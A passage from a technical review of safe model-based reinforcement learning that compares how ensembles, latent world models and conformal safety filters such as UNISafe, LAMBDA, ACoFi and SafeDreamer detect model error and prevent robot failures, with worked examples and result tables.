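The five members in the earlier example predict distances of 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6 metres. With σ at 0.2 metres, u is 0.96. Raising σ to 1 metre makes the predictions overlap much more and lowers u to 0.11. The highest possible u for five members is ln 5, or about 1.61, which occurs when their predictions do not overlap at all.

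The variance of the five means is 0.24 in both cases. Seo and colleagues call a measure based on this variance "total uncertainty", because noisy data can make the members' means differ even in familiar situations. A filter that uses this measure may therefore intervene just because an outcome is noisy.

### Why the ensemble is separate from the world model

Training several complete world models would be more direct, but an RSSM's encoder and dynamics train together, so the latent state that each member should predict keeps changing. The RSSM also learns by matching distributions, whereas standard ensemble training needs a fixed target. The large and growing size of world models is another obstacle. UNISafe's separate ensemble needs 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and predicting a latent state and its uncertainty takes less than 0.1 seconds.

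Some earlier methods kept one encoder and trained several dynamics networks, choosing one at random at each training step. Seo and colleagues tested this design on a simulated car whose recordings contained no unsafe states. The design's fallback policy kept the car safe in 92.5% of runs, compared with 96.7% for UNISafe.

Because the ensemble is separate from the world model, however, it measures how well small networks can predict the encoded transitions, which does not necessarily reflect how reliable the world model is. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may not faithfully capture the world model's uncertainty.

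### Treating uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe adds the uncertainty u to the latent state and changes the safety margin to

ℓ(z, u) = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. Suppose κ is 1, ε is 0.5 and the classifier gives a predicted state a comfortable margin of 0.8. If u is 0.96, the new margin is min{0.8, −0.46} = −0.46, so the state counts as a failure.

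The rest of the training is the same as for a plain latent safety filter. The safety value keeps the worst margin along a trajectory, so the imagined car's entry into the rectangle now counts even if the car then reappears somewhere safe. A state now counts as doomed if every course of action leads either to a known failure or to a transition the ensemble cannot predict. The fallback policy therefore learns to escape through transitions the ensemble can predict.

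While the robot is running, the filter replaces any action whose safety value is low or whose uncertainty exceeds ε. In an extended version, the robot stops and waits for a person if the fallback action is also too uncertain.

### What the threshold guarantees

By definition, nobody has a representative set of situations that the training data missed. Seo and colleagues therefore use conformal calibration on familiar recordings only. For their block-handling test, the procedure was:

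1. Hold out 100 recordings from training.
2. In each one, find the uncertainty that 95% of the transitions stay below.
3. Sort these 100 values and take the 96th smallest as ε.

If a new recording comes from the same source, there is at least a 95% chance that 95% or more of its transitions will stay below the threshold ε. The remaining transitions can still cause false alarms. In a 60-step episode, three could exceed the threshold without violating the guarantee.

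The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers. If all five ensemble members agree on an unfamiliar transition, it will not be flagged. The guarantee also applies only to data similar to the held-out recordings, and the fallback policy may choose very different actions from those recorded.

Even so, the calibrated threshold worked well in the car test without unsafe recordings. The filter classified 5% of doomed or unsafe states as safe. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased this to 56%. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced it to 3%, but the filter then rejected 15% of safe states instead of 7%.

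### When failure data are scarce

In another car test, the only obstacle was a circle in the middle. The training data contained 1,000 expert drives that avoided both the circle and every doomed state, plus some random drives that could enter either. Seo and colleagues varied the number of random drives and measured balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Random drives | States already in a failure | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
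|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

The ensemble helped most when the data contained few failures, and made no difference once the data included 500 random drives. An ensemble can therefore partly replace failure data, which is useful when crashing a robot hundreds of times would be unacceptable.

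With 50 random drives, the plain filter classified 30% of doomed or unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. The fallback policies differed less. From 181 difficult starting points, where the car was heading for the circle, UNISafe's policy avoided it 82% of the time and the plain filter's 63%. Across about 10,000 starting points, most of them easier, the plain filter's policy succeeded 98% of the time and UNISafe's 97%.

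In this test, UNISafe also used information that a real robot with only a camera would not have. Leaving the area covered by the images was safe but unfamiliar, so Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there.

### Pulling a block from a stack

The largest test used a simulated robot arm with two cameras. The arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. A DreamerV3 policy performed the task, and its earlier runs supplied 3,000 safe and unsafe recordings. Seo and colleagues tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

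| Method | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had about 100 fewer failures per 1,000 episodes than the plain filter, but only 40 more successes. Unfinished episodes, in which the robot neither dropped a block nor completed the task, rose by 70. Much of the added safety therefore came from the robot leaving more tasks unfinished.

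Seo and colleagues describe UNISafe as having the lowest failure rate, but the rate for the version with total uncertainty was two percentage points lower, a gap that could be due to chance. The version with total uncertainty also left far more episodes unfinished, which supports their argument that a filter should separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Among the episodes that finished, 22% ended in failure with UNISafe and 25% with total uncertainty.

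The version trained only on successes had no examples of failure, so it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. Its 28% failure rate suggests that an ensemble does not fully replace such examples.

### Other policies and harder blocks

A filter should also work with policies other than the one that produced its training data. Seo and colleagues tested a second policy, trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations, and a harder version of the task with varied block sizes, weights and friction.

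| Policy and task | Failures: no filter | Failures: plain filter | Failures: UNISafe | Unfinished: no filter | Unfinished: UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, harder | 52% | 49% | 22% | 0% | 14% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 51% | 15% | 4% | 28% |
| Imitation, harder | 58% | 62% | 31% | 25% | 31% |

With the imitation policy, the plain filter led to more failures than no filter. A likely reason is that its fallback policy had learned to take unfamiliar actions that looked safe only in the world model. UNISafe reduced failures in every case and also raised the share of safe successes, though only from 52% to 57% on the standard task with the imitation policy.

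Seo and colleagues also tried using uncertainty in the policy's training instead of in a filter. They trained a policy on recordings with LOMPO, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the ensemble's uncertainty from the reward. It failed in 63% of standard episodes and 95% of harder ones. Adding UNISafe lowered these figures to 26% and 36%, but a third of the standard episodes and almost a quarter of the harder ones were left unfinished. With a penalty, a large enough reward can still outweigh high uncertainty, whereas the filter sets a limit on uncertainty. Seo and colleagues report only one penalty strength, so a larger penalty might have worked better.

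### The Jenga test

A real robot arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data consisted of 720 recordings, 90 of which contained failures. For the main comparison, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, while a filter could intervene. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe.

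The plain filter used a safety-value threshold of 0.2, and UNISafe used 0.05. Seo and colleagues raised the plain filter's threshold because that filter's safety values were too high. A higher threshold makes a filter intervene sooner, so this difference should have helped the plain filter.

The replays measured only whether the filter prevented a collapse, because the recorded actions could not adapt to its interventions and finish the task. In a separate demonstration, a person controlling the arm could still tilt the tower and handle blocks with UNISafe running. The blocks had nearly the same arrangement in every trial. Seo and colleagues note that the model cannot reliably protect a tower with an entirely different arrangement, although the ensemble can detect that it is unfamiliar and stop the robot.

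### Sampling several world models

*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As et al., 2022) introduces LAMBDA, an agent that obtains several versions of an RSSM with less computation than training each one separately. LAMBDA trains one model, fits a normal distribution to the weights it passes through during training, and draws new sets of weights from that distribution. This technique is called stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG). Each draw is a complete world model that should fit the data roughly as well as the original.

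LAMBDA draws five models and runs 15-step imagined rollouts in each. It trains its policy on the highest predicted reward and the highest predicted cost among the five. Suppose the models predict costs of 12, 18, 20, 22 and 31 for a policy, and the limit is 25. The average, 20.6, is under the limit, but LAMBDA uses 31 and raises the penalty for cost.

Using the highest reward encourages exploration, because a policy is worth trying if even one model predicts a very high reward for it. Exploration is discouraged where any model predicts danger, because LAMBDA also uses the highest cost. The two values can come from different models, so LAMBDA may judge a policy by a combination of reward and cost that no single model predicts.

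As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six image-based tasks in Safety Gym, with five training runs per task. After training, its average cost per episode was between 9.1 and 23.1, below the limit of 25 on every task. None of the three model-free methods they compared it with met the limit on all six tasks.

LAMBDA did not prevent violations while it learned. On the simplest task, 3.4% of its training steps were unsafe. To compare methods across tasks, As and colleagues divided each method's rate of unsafe training steps by that of an agent trained without constraints. LAMBDA averaged 47% of the unconstrained agent's rate, while two model-free methods with adaptive penalties averaged 40% and 41%. As and colleagues leave safety during training as an open question.

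As and colleagues also tested a version of LAMBDA that averaged the trajectories predicted by the five models. It generally earned less reward and learned more slowly than LAMBDA, and they report that LAMBDA found safer policies. But averaging removed the optimism about reward as well as the pessimism about cost, so the test does not show how much of LAMBDA's safety came from planning for the worst model.

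Sampling did not help when the images hid something important. LAMBDA failed to learn a task in which the robot pushes a box that blocks its view of the goal. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

SWAG's samples may also be too similar because they all come from one training run, while UNISafe's networks start from separate random weights. LAMBDA varies its learning rate in cycles to spread the samples out, but nobody seems to have compared its approach with UNISafe's on the same safety task.

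### An ensemble on top of a finished autoencoder

Training the encoder first and then keeping it fixed removes the problem of a changing target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) trained a variational autoencoder on 64 by 64 pixel images, and then a probabilistic dynamics model similar to the ensemble in PETS. Other networks estimated the value of a state, the chance of violating a constraint, and a *safe set*, the region the agent restricts its exploration to. All of these kept learning once the agent began to act, while the encoder stayed fixed.

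The agent first learned from demonstrations that either reached the goal or deliberately broke the constraint. With too few demonstrations, it stopped exploring. In a task where a point moves around a block, agents with fewer than 125 demonstrations earned no reward. Their first attempts rarely reached the goal, so the safe set shrank after each update. After 50 updates it had almost disappeared, and the agents stayed at their starting position because they predicted that every move would be unsafe.

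Quessy and colleagues addressed this with "optimistic forgetting", which discards the last 25 episodes from the training data if they earned too little reward. With this change, 25 demonstrations were enough. The change also let the agent use 125 demonstrations to learn a harder version of the task, in which the images did not show the point's speed.

However, the discarded episodes may contain the agent's most recent evidence of danger. The experiments mainly measure reward, not violations, so they do not show whether the agent explored more safely or just explored more. They also do not isolate the effect of the ensemble, because every version used the same type of dynamics model.

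### Estimating uncertainty with one network

*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the need for several networks. Its method, MUARL, uses *evidential learning*, in which one network estimates both the outcome and the amount of evidence for it. In a common form of this technique,

epistemic variance = aleatoric variance / ν,

where ν acts like a count of relevant examples. If the aleatoric variance is 0.04, a ν of 100 gives an epistemic variance of 0.0004, while a ν of one sixth gives 0.24. The network has to learn to output a low ν for situations it has never encountered, and its training data cannot directly teach it to do so.

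MUARL builds on TD-MPC2, which plans with a latent world model but has no decoder. Because MUARL therefore does not train like a variational autoencoder, its results may not carry over to an RSSM. Its planner has two adaptive multipliers, one for predicted safety costs and one for model uncertainty. In a driving task, MUARL detected out-of-distribution situations much better than an ensemble did. On navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, it had lower total safety costs than model-free methods and other model-based ones, and its task performance was competitive.

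### How much caution is worth its cost

Of these methods, only UNISafe has a direct comparison between the same latent safety filter with and without an ensemble. In the block test, whether the reduction in failures justifies the unfinished episodes depends on how harmful a failure is. Suppose a safe success is worth 1 point, an unfinished episode 0, and a failure −c. The average scores are then:

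- Plain latent filter: 0.68 − 0.30c
- UNISafe: 0.72 − 0.20c
- UNISafe with total uncertainty: 0.54 − 0.18c

UNISafe scores higher than the plain filter for any positive c. The version with total uncertainty scores higher than UNISafe only if c exceeds 9, meaning that a failure is more than 9 times as bad as a success is good. But once c exceeds 3.6, UNISafe's score is negative, and not attempting the task would be better. By this measure, the more cautious version with total uncertainty is never the best choice.

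This scoring treats an unfinished task as harmless. That is reasonable for a robot arm that can stop above a table, but if the filter stops a car on a motorway because the ensemble's models disagree, it may cause an accident.

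## Why can an ensemble stay confident when a latent model is wrong?

UNISafe relies on its ensemble members disagreeing when the world model is wrong, but they can agree on a wrong prediction. Two 2026 papers document this in RSSMs, with different causes. Berger and colleagues found that imagined rollouts drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, where the members agree. Cao and Bansal made a simulated car move faster than it had in training, and the members' disagreement did not increase.

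### Drift towards familiar latent states

Berger and colleagues trained RSSMs on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three robots run or hop. Each task had five training runs of a million steps. As in UNISafe, they measured disagreement among five separate networks that predict the next latent state.

For each training run, the ten states with the lowest disagreement served as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. Ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps began from each start, with the trained policy choosing the actions. Body positions were then decoded from the latent states and compared with the positions the simulator produced under the same actions.

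The physical error grew after both familiar and unfamiliar starts. After a familiar start, disagreement stayed low for all 50 steps. After an unfamiliar start, it began high but soon fell to the level seen after familiar starts, while the error kept growing. RSSMs with normal distributions and those with categorical distributions behaved similarly.

A simple example shows how error can grow while disagreement falls. Suppose the recordings contain only cars near the middle of the lane, and a rollout starts 2 metres to one side. The real car would stay 2 metres off, but at every step the model moves the imagined car a fifth of the way back to the middle. After k steps,

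imagined offset = 2 × 0.8ᵏ and error = 2 − 2 × 0.8ᵏ.

After ten steps, the imagined car is 0.21 metres from the middle and the error is 1.79 metres. If the ensemble's disagreement is proportional to the imagined car's offset, it has fallen by 89%. A van parked at the side of the road would stop the real car, but the imagined car would drive past it.

A gradual drift is harder to detect than the imagined car that jumped out of a forbidden rectangle in UNISafe's test, because it may not contain a single strange transition like that jump. If the ensemble disagrees strongly at an unfamiliar start, UNISafe would still count that against the rollout. But the rollouts from familiar starts went wrong without high disagreement at any point.

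Part of the fall in disagreement after unfamiliar starts may come from how Berger and colleagues selected those starts. States chosen for extreme disagreement tend to be followed by states with less extreme disagreement, even if nothing pulls the rollout in a particular direction. This objection does not apply to the familiar starts.

The model also consistently predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave in imagined rollouts, although its reward predictions were accurate when it received a real image at every step. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar states come mostly from an agent that performs well, so drifting towards them raises the predicted reward. The policy may also contribute, because it learned inside the same model and may favour actions whose results the model overestimates. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

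A violation predictor could fail in the same way. If most familiar states are safe, a rollout that drifts towards them will look safer than it should. Berger and colleagues did not test this, since their tasks had no unsafe states.

Berger and colleagues also looked at an ensemble that predicts physical states. From an unfamiliar start, its predictions became unstable, but its members disagreed strongly, so the error was at least detectable. This contrast is qualitative. It is based on plots of selected rollouts, and the two models learned different versions of a running-cheetah task. The researchers describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding. They suspect that the latent model's drift comes from training the dynamics like a variational autoencoder. If so, better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it.

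### Losing an obstacle during a rollout

A single object can also disappear from a rollout. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained an RSSM on 96,000 frames of expert driving in the CARLA simulator, together with a small network that detects obstacles from the latent state. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random scene with an obstacle scores higher than a random scene without one, so guessing gives 0.5.

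| Latent state | AUC of the obstacle detector |
|---|---|
| Based on a real image | 0.85 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.79 |
| After 5 imagined steps | 0.77 |
| After 10 imagined steps | 0.74 |
| After 15 imagined steps | 0.71 |

Disagreement among five prediction networks was almost the same whether or not there was an obstacle that could disappear from the predicted rollout, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after fifteen. The planner avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator gave it their coordinates and other help, but none of nine without that help.

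Kwon and colleagues trained only one world model. Their detector learned from states based on real images, so some of the decline in AUC may come from a mismatch between those states and imagined ones. They argue that a constant mismatch would lower the AUC only once, at the first step, but the AUC kept falling.

### A car that moves faster than in training

Cao and Bansal trained an RSSM on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The car entered the zone and hit an obstacle. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision, and maps of the score show no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. The ensemble members had all learned from drives at the normal speed, so they made similar wrong predictions.

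The comparison included ACoFi, a filter that monitors the learned safety value instead of an ensemble. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, designed it to demand a wider safety margin after the safety value has proved too optimistic. After each step, it computes

score = max{Q − R, 0},

where Q is the safety value that the filter assigned to the action beforehand and R is the updated value after the next image. If Q was 0.5 and R is 0.3, the score is 0.2. A run of high scores raises the threshold for later actions.

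In a simulated driving task with 25 runs of 1,000 steps, a filter with a fixed threshold averaged 140 unsafe steps per run, while ACoFi averaged between 20 and 54, depending on its settings. But Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety value was negative, not when the car hit something, so the count is only as reliable as the function the filter is supposed to correct.

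The slippery zone exposed this weakness, and ACoFi's car crashed too. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the updated safety value was no lower than the earlier one. Q and R come from the same learned function, so they can match while both are wrong.

### Measuring the model's error directly

The filter that Cao and Bansal built works as follows:

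1. The model predicts the next latent state.
2. The agent acts, and the encoder infers the actual latent state with the help of the new image.
3. The filter records the distance between the two as the prediction error.
4. From the recorded errors, it sets a radius around the model's next prediction.
5. It searches the latent states within that radius for the lowest safety value. If this value is at or below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

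*Adaptive conformal inference* determines the radius. Ordinary conformal calibration sets a threshold once, whereas the adaptive version corrects itself while the agent runs. It keeps a working error rate αₜ and chooses the radius so that a share 1 − αₜ of the past errors lie within it. After each step it applies

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise.

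In their robot tests, Cao and Bansal used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. The two changes balance when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take αₜ from 0.2 to zero, and the radius then expands to a preset maximum. The filter also starts at this maximum because it has no error data yet.

Without the maximum, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

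(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ).

After 1,000 steps, the bound is 1.7 percentage points. After 100 steps, which take a robot less than 7 seconds at 15 actions a second, it is 17 points, so the share of misses could be anywhere from 3% to 37%. The bound needs no assumption about the data because it follows from the update rule. But it limits only how often the radius is too small, not when, so the misses could all fall in the few seconds before an accident.

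The maximum radius weakens the guarantee further, because an error beyond it is always a miss. Cao and Bansal impose it to keep the search from including latent states that correspond to nothing physical. With the settings for their real robot, the guarantee is a 75% chance that the share of misses in a new run is at most 45%, plus the term above. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can make them different.

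The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the slippery zone. The radius widened, the lowest safety value within it fell, and the fallback policy steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

### Tests with a robot arm

Cao and Bansal also trained a filter for a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the learned model had only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the other methods'. They then created larger errors by changing the model's time step or delaying the images by up to four steps.

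Under these changes, UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many episodes unfinished because its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold. Each time, the fallback policy took over, and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the arm's many kinds of contact make the ensemble members disagree more often than in the car test. The ensemble was too sensitive in the arm test, although the same type of ensemble had been too insensitive in another test. The error-based filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi, but its share of unfinished episodes also rose.

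Cao and Bansal tested four filters on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each filter, they replayed 20 recorded throws that had succeeded and 20 that had failed in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. The table shows how many of the failed throws each filter prevented from failing again.

| Condition | Error-based filter | UNISafe | LatentSafe and ACoFi |
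|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary throws | Many | Many | Many |
| Sudden jerk of the dustpan | Many | Many | Few |
| Images delayed by ten steps | Many | At most half as many | At most half as many |

UNISafe's ensemble receives the action as an input, so its members can disagree about an unfamiliar sudden movement. But a delayed image looks familiar, and in Cao and Bansal's example, disagreement stayed low despite large prediction errors. The replays also favoured UNISafe in one respect, because an arm that follows a recording does not get stuck as the simulated arm did.

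The error-based filter searches for the lowest safety value, so it needed 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. This still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 actions a second.

### Changes that the ensemble's inputs do not reveal

The drift that Berger and colleagues observed arises in the latent dynamics. The slippery zone is a separate problem that an ensemble on physical states would not necessarily solve. If its members received only the car's position and heading, they would probably agree with each other inside the zone, just as models trained on dry roads can agree with each other when tested on ice.

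A change can also be visible to the camera without affecting disagreement. Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested this in *Nothing to Disagree About* with DINO-WM, the transformer-based model that LatentSafe used for the bag of sweets. Three networks predicted how a simulated block moves when a robot pushes it. Khan and Šiljak changed the environment partway through 200 runs and measured how the physical error and the disagreement in one-step-ahead predictions responded.

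| Change | Physical error multiplied by | Disagreement multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between robot and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting, same physics | About 1 | 1.13 |

An alarm set to go off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of runs with a slippery floor. But the gap between each prediction and the next image doubled on the slippery floor, which supports Cao and Bansal's approach.

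The model's three input frames contained evidence of the slippery floor, which a separate classifier could recognise from the same frames with an AUC of 0.77. The prediction networks did not use this evidence. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all sign of motion, the prediction error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%. In training, the block had moved only while the robot pushed it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame, and using past motion would have improved the predictions little. Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not help, because none of its members would represent the floor's slipperiness.

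Their ensemble did not show the drift towards familiar states, and its disagreement kept rising over 50 imagined steps in ordinary conditions. This fits the explanation that Berger and colleagues propose, because DINO-WM does not train like a variational autoencoder, but the two models differ in many other ways. Disagreement still became a worse guide to the physical error further ahead. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 when both put all cases in the same order, fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 after fifteen. Vakalis (2026) similarly found, in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, that ensemble disagreement ranks errors only near the training data.

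Khan and Šiljak studied one task and trained their three networks for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training does not explain that result.

The two causes need different remedies. Comparing each prediction with the next image can detect a slippery floor, but it may not detect the drift. In the tests by Berger and colleagues, predictions from familiar starting points stayed accurate when the model received a new image at every step, and became inaccurate only in long rollouts without images. A filter that measures one-step errors would therefore keep a small radius, even if its safety value was trained on rollouts that drifted. None of these papers tested that combination.

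### Predicting and preventing hallucination

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, take a broader view. They use "hallucination" for a rollout that looks plausible but departs from what would really happen, and they attribute it mainly to gaps in the training data. They trained a model similar to Dreamer 4, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds:

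- The encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. An unfamiliar maze, for example, comes out with the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The prediction hardly depends on the action, so braking and accelerating would lead to the same imagined future.
- The rollout contains an impossible event, such as a Pong ball that jumps back into play after a point.

To predict these failures, Hansen and Wang compute three numbers while the model runs. The first is the distance between a predicted latent state and the state obtained by decoding it into an image and encoding that image again. The second is how much the prediction changes during the last denoising steps. The third is the variance between predictions that start from different random noise. They divide each number by the usual amount of motion in the scene because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000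 held-out sequences, each number had an absolute rank correlation of about 0.8 with the quality of the rollout.

These warnings are useful and need no labels or extra networks. But the sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, so the test does not show whether a hidden change, such as a slippery floor, would affect the numbers. The variance between random starts also comes from a single set of weights, so it can miss errors that all the samples share.

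To prevent errors, Hansen and Wang first sampled the training data evenly by task instead of by frame, because a few tasks with long episodes had dominated the samples. This improved the rollouts and made them depend more on the actions. They then collected 50 new recordings for each of ten unseen tasks, choosing actions for which the model's warning signal was high. The table gives the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a planner that uses the model.

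| New recordings | Planner's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen by the warning signal | 0.33 |
| Expert policy | 0.36 |
| Human players | 0.36 |
| All sources together | 0.39 |

The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The tasks were also simulated and had no safety constraints. On a real car, seeking out the situations that the model predicts least accurately could cause accidents, so this kind of data collection would need a safety filter.

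More data can reduce both causes of false agreement only if it covers the right conditions. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on floors with different friction would probably solve the slippery-floor problem, but that the next environment would differ in something else that training had held constant. *MEND* (2026) proposes repairing errors while the model runs, by moving suspicious parts of a predicted latent state towards valid ones. This may remove a corrupted patch of the scene, but how it would help is less clear when every predicted state already looks valid, as in a rollout that has drifted back to familiar states.

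## Which approach has had fewer safety violations in tests?

In the few tests that include both, agents with a latent world model had fewer safety violations than agents with a probabilistic ensemble. But the agents also differed in their inputs, cost limits or planners, and no experiment so far has compared the two types of model with everything else equal.

### What a fair comparison needs

To compare two agents' safety violations fairly, both need the same task, observations, amount of training data and cost limit, and their violations must be counted the same way. They also need the same method of choosing actions, because even a perfect model doesn't guarantee safety. Huang and colleagues gave a planner the true Safety-Gymnasium simulator instead of a learned model, and it still had trouble avoiding the moving obstacles in the button-pressing task. They attribute this to the planner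 looking only 15 steps ahead, with no estimate of later costs.

The cost limit can change an algorithm's results considerably. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) ran PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 25 and 2. On the easiest task, the stricter limit reduced the average cost per episode from 19.7 to 13.5 and the reward from 14.5 to 8.5.

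*PIGDreamer* (2025) compares a latent-model agent that had a safety cost limit of 2 with model-free agents that had a limit of 25. When a simulated car had to reach a series of goals, PIGDreamer's cost was 4.2, about twice its limit. CPO, a model-free method, had a cost of 28.2, only slightly over its limit, and earned more reward (23.2 against 14.5).

A method can also do worse in a comparison because the researchers didn't get it to work properly. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a study of a model that predicts robot movement, with an RSSM as one of the baselines. The RSSM's long-range prediction error was 18 times the main model's, although the original study had found that a similarly trained RSSM performed about as well as the main model. The paper acknowledges that its own RSSM may be at fault. It measured prediction error rather than safety violations, but a badly tuned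 baseline could distort a comparison of violations in the same way.

### Why raw counts cannot be ranked

SafeDreamer and the agent in *ActSafe* (2024) both use RSSMs to learn from images, and both steer simulated robots around hazards. ActSafe trains an ensemble of RSSMs and is designed to use only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit in every member. Among those policies, it first chooses ones that lead to situations where the members' predictions differ, so that new data can reduce the differences. Later, it chooses policies that maximise reward.

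The main SafeDreamer results average safety violations over ten test episodes after training. ActSafe's results measure violations while the agent is still learning, but leave out a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalises unsafe behaviour.

Suppose an agent trains for a million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps. It is in an unsafe state for 5% of the first 200,000 steps, 0.1% of the remaining 800,000, and none of the steps in its test episodes.

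| What is counted | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|
| Test episodes after training | 0 |
| Training after the warm-up | 1 |
| All of training | 10.8 |

The same agent could appear to have a perfect or a poor safety record, depending on the stage of learning at which violations are counted. Comparing SafeDreamer's published figure with ActSafe's would therefore mostly compare two stages of learning.

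### SafeDreamer against an ensemble

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with an ensemble method on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where a Point or Car robot had to reach goals. The ensemble method, MBPPO-Lag, trains a policy on data from eight probabilistic networks and uses an adaptive penalty for cost. Both agents received lists of numbers instead of images, so the comparison avoids a difference in input type, the most common difference between the two approaches.

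SafeDreamer earned more reward than MBPPO-Lag and had a lower safety cost. MBPPO-Lag's reward stopped rising once its cost had fallen fairly low. Huang and colleagues ran each experiment five times but show these results only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the difference is.

Several other things differed:

- SafeDreamer had a cost limit of 0 and MBPPO-Lag a limit of 2.
- SafeDreamer worked out the cost from its reconstruction of the observation, without using its learned cost predictor.
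- Huang and colleagues enlarged the networks of the model-free baselines from two layers of 64 units to four layers of 512, to make the comparison fairer. MBPPO-Lag's policy kept its original two layers of 64.

The result favours SafeDreamer as a complete agent, but it doesn't show that the variational model was the reason. SafeDreamer's larger comparison, on five image-based tasks, included no ordinary ensemble. On those tasks, SafeDreamer had far fewer safety violations than LAMBDA without estimating epistemic uncertainty. But SafeDreamer builds on the third version of Dreamer and LAMBDA on the first, so the difference doesn't show that estimating uncertainty is unhelpful.

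### SPOWL against SafeDreamer

Latyshev and colleagues reran SafeDreamer alongside their own method, SPOWL. SPOWL has a latent world model but no decoder, so it isn't trained like a variational autoencoder. Its encoder and dynamics model learn to predict the next latent state, the reward and cost, and the long-term values of both.

SPOWL chooses each action as follows:

1. The model rolls out three-step plans from the current latent state. Some follow the policy, and others contain randomly sampled actions.
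2. The agent averages the estimated reward and cost of the plans that follow the policy.
3. It keeps the plans with at least the average reward and at most the average cost, and searches further around the best of them.
4. It takes the first action of the resulting plan if its value networks rate that action at least as rewarding as the policy's own action and no more costly. Otherwise the policy acts.

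The thresholds therefore change as the policy improves. A fixed threshold is hard to choose. If each three-step plan may incur a cost of 1, a 200-step episode could accumulate a cost of about 67, but a much stricter threshold kept the agent from exploring enough to learn the task.

All agents in the comparison received lidar readings (distances to nearby objects in many directions) and measurements of the robot's own body. The table shows the results after 5 million training steps. Training cost is the average cost per 100 steps over all of training.

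| Task | Reward: SPOWL | Reward: SafeDreamer | Test cost: SPOWL | Test cost: SafeDreamer | Training cost: SPOWL | Training cost: SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals, easier | 26.9 | 12.0 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| Point, goals, harder | 13.7 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 0 | 2.80 | 2.21 |
| Point, push a box | 18.7 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 7.3 | 1.03 | 0.71 |
| Point, press buttons | 10.0 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 0.3 | 2.69 | 1.59 |
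| Car, goals | 31.3 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.13 | 1.27 |
| Doggo, goals | 19.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 2.86 | 2.60 |
| Ant, goals | 38.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.75 | 2.18 |

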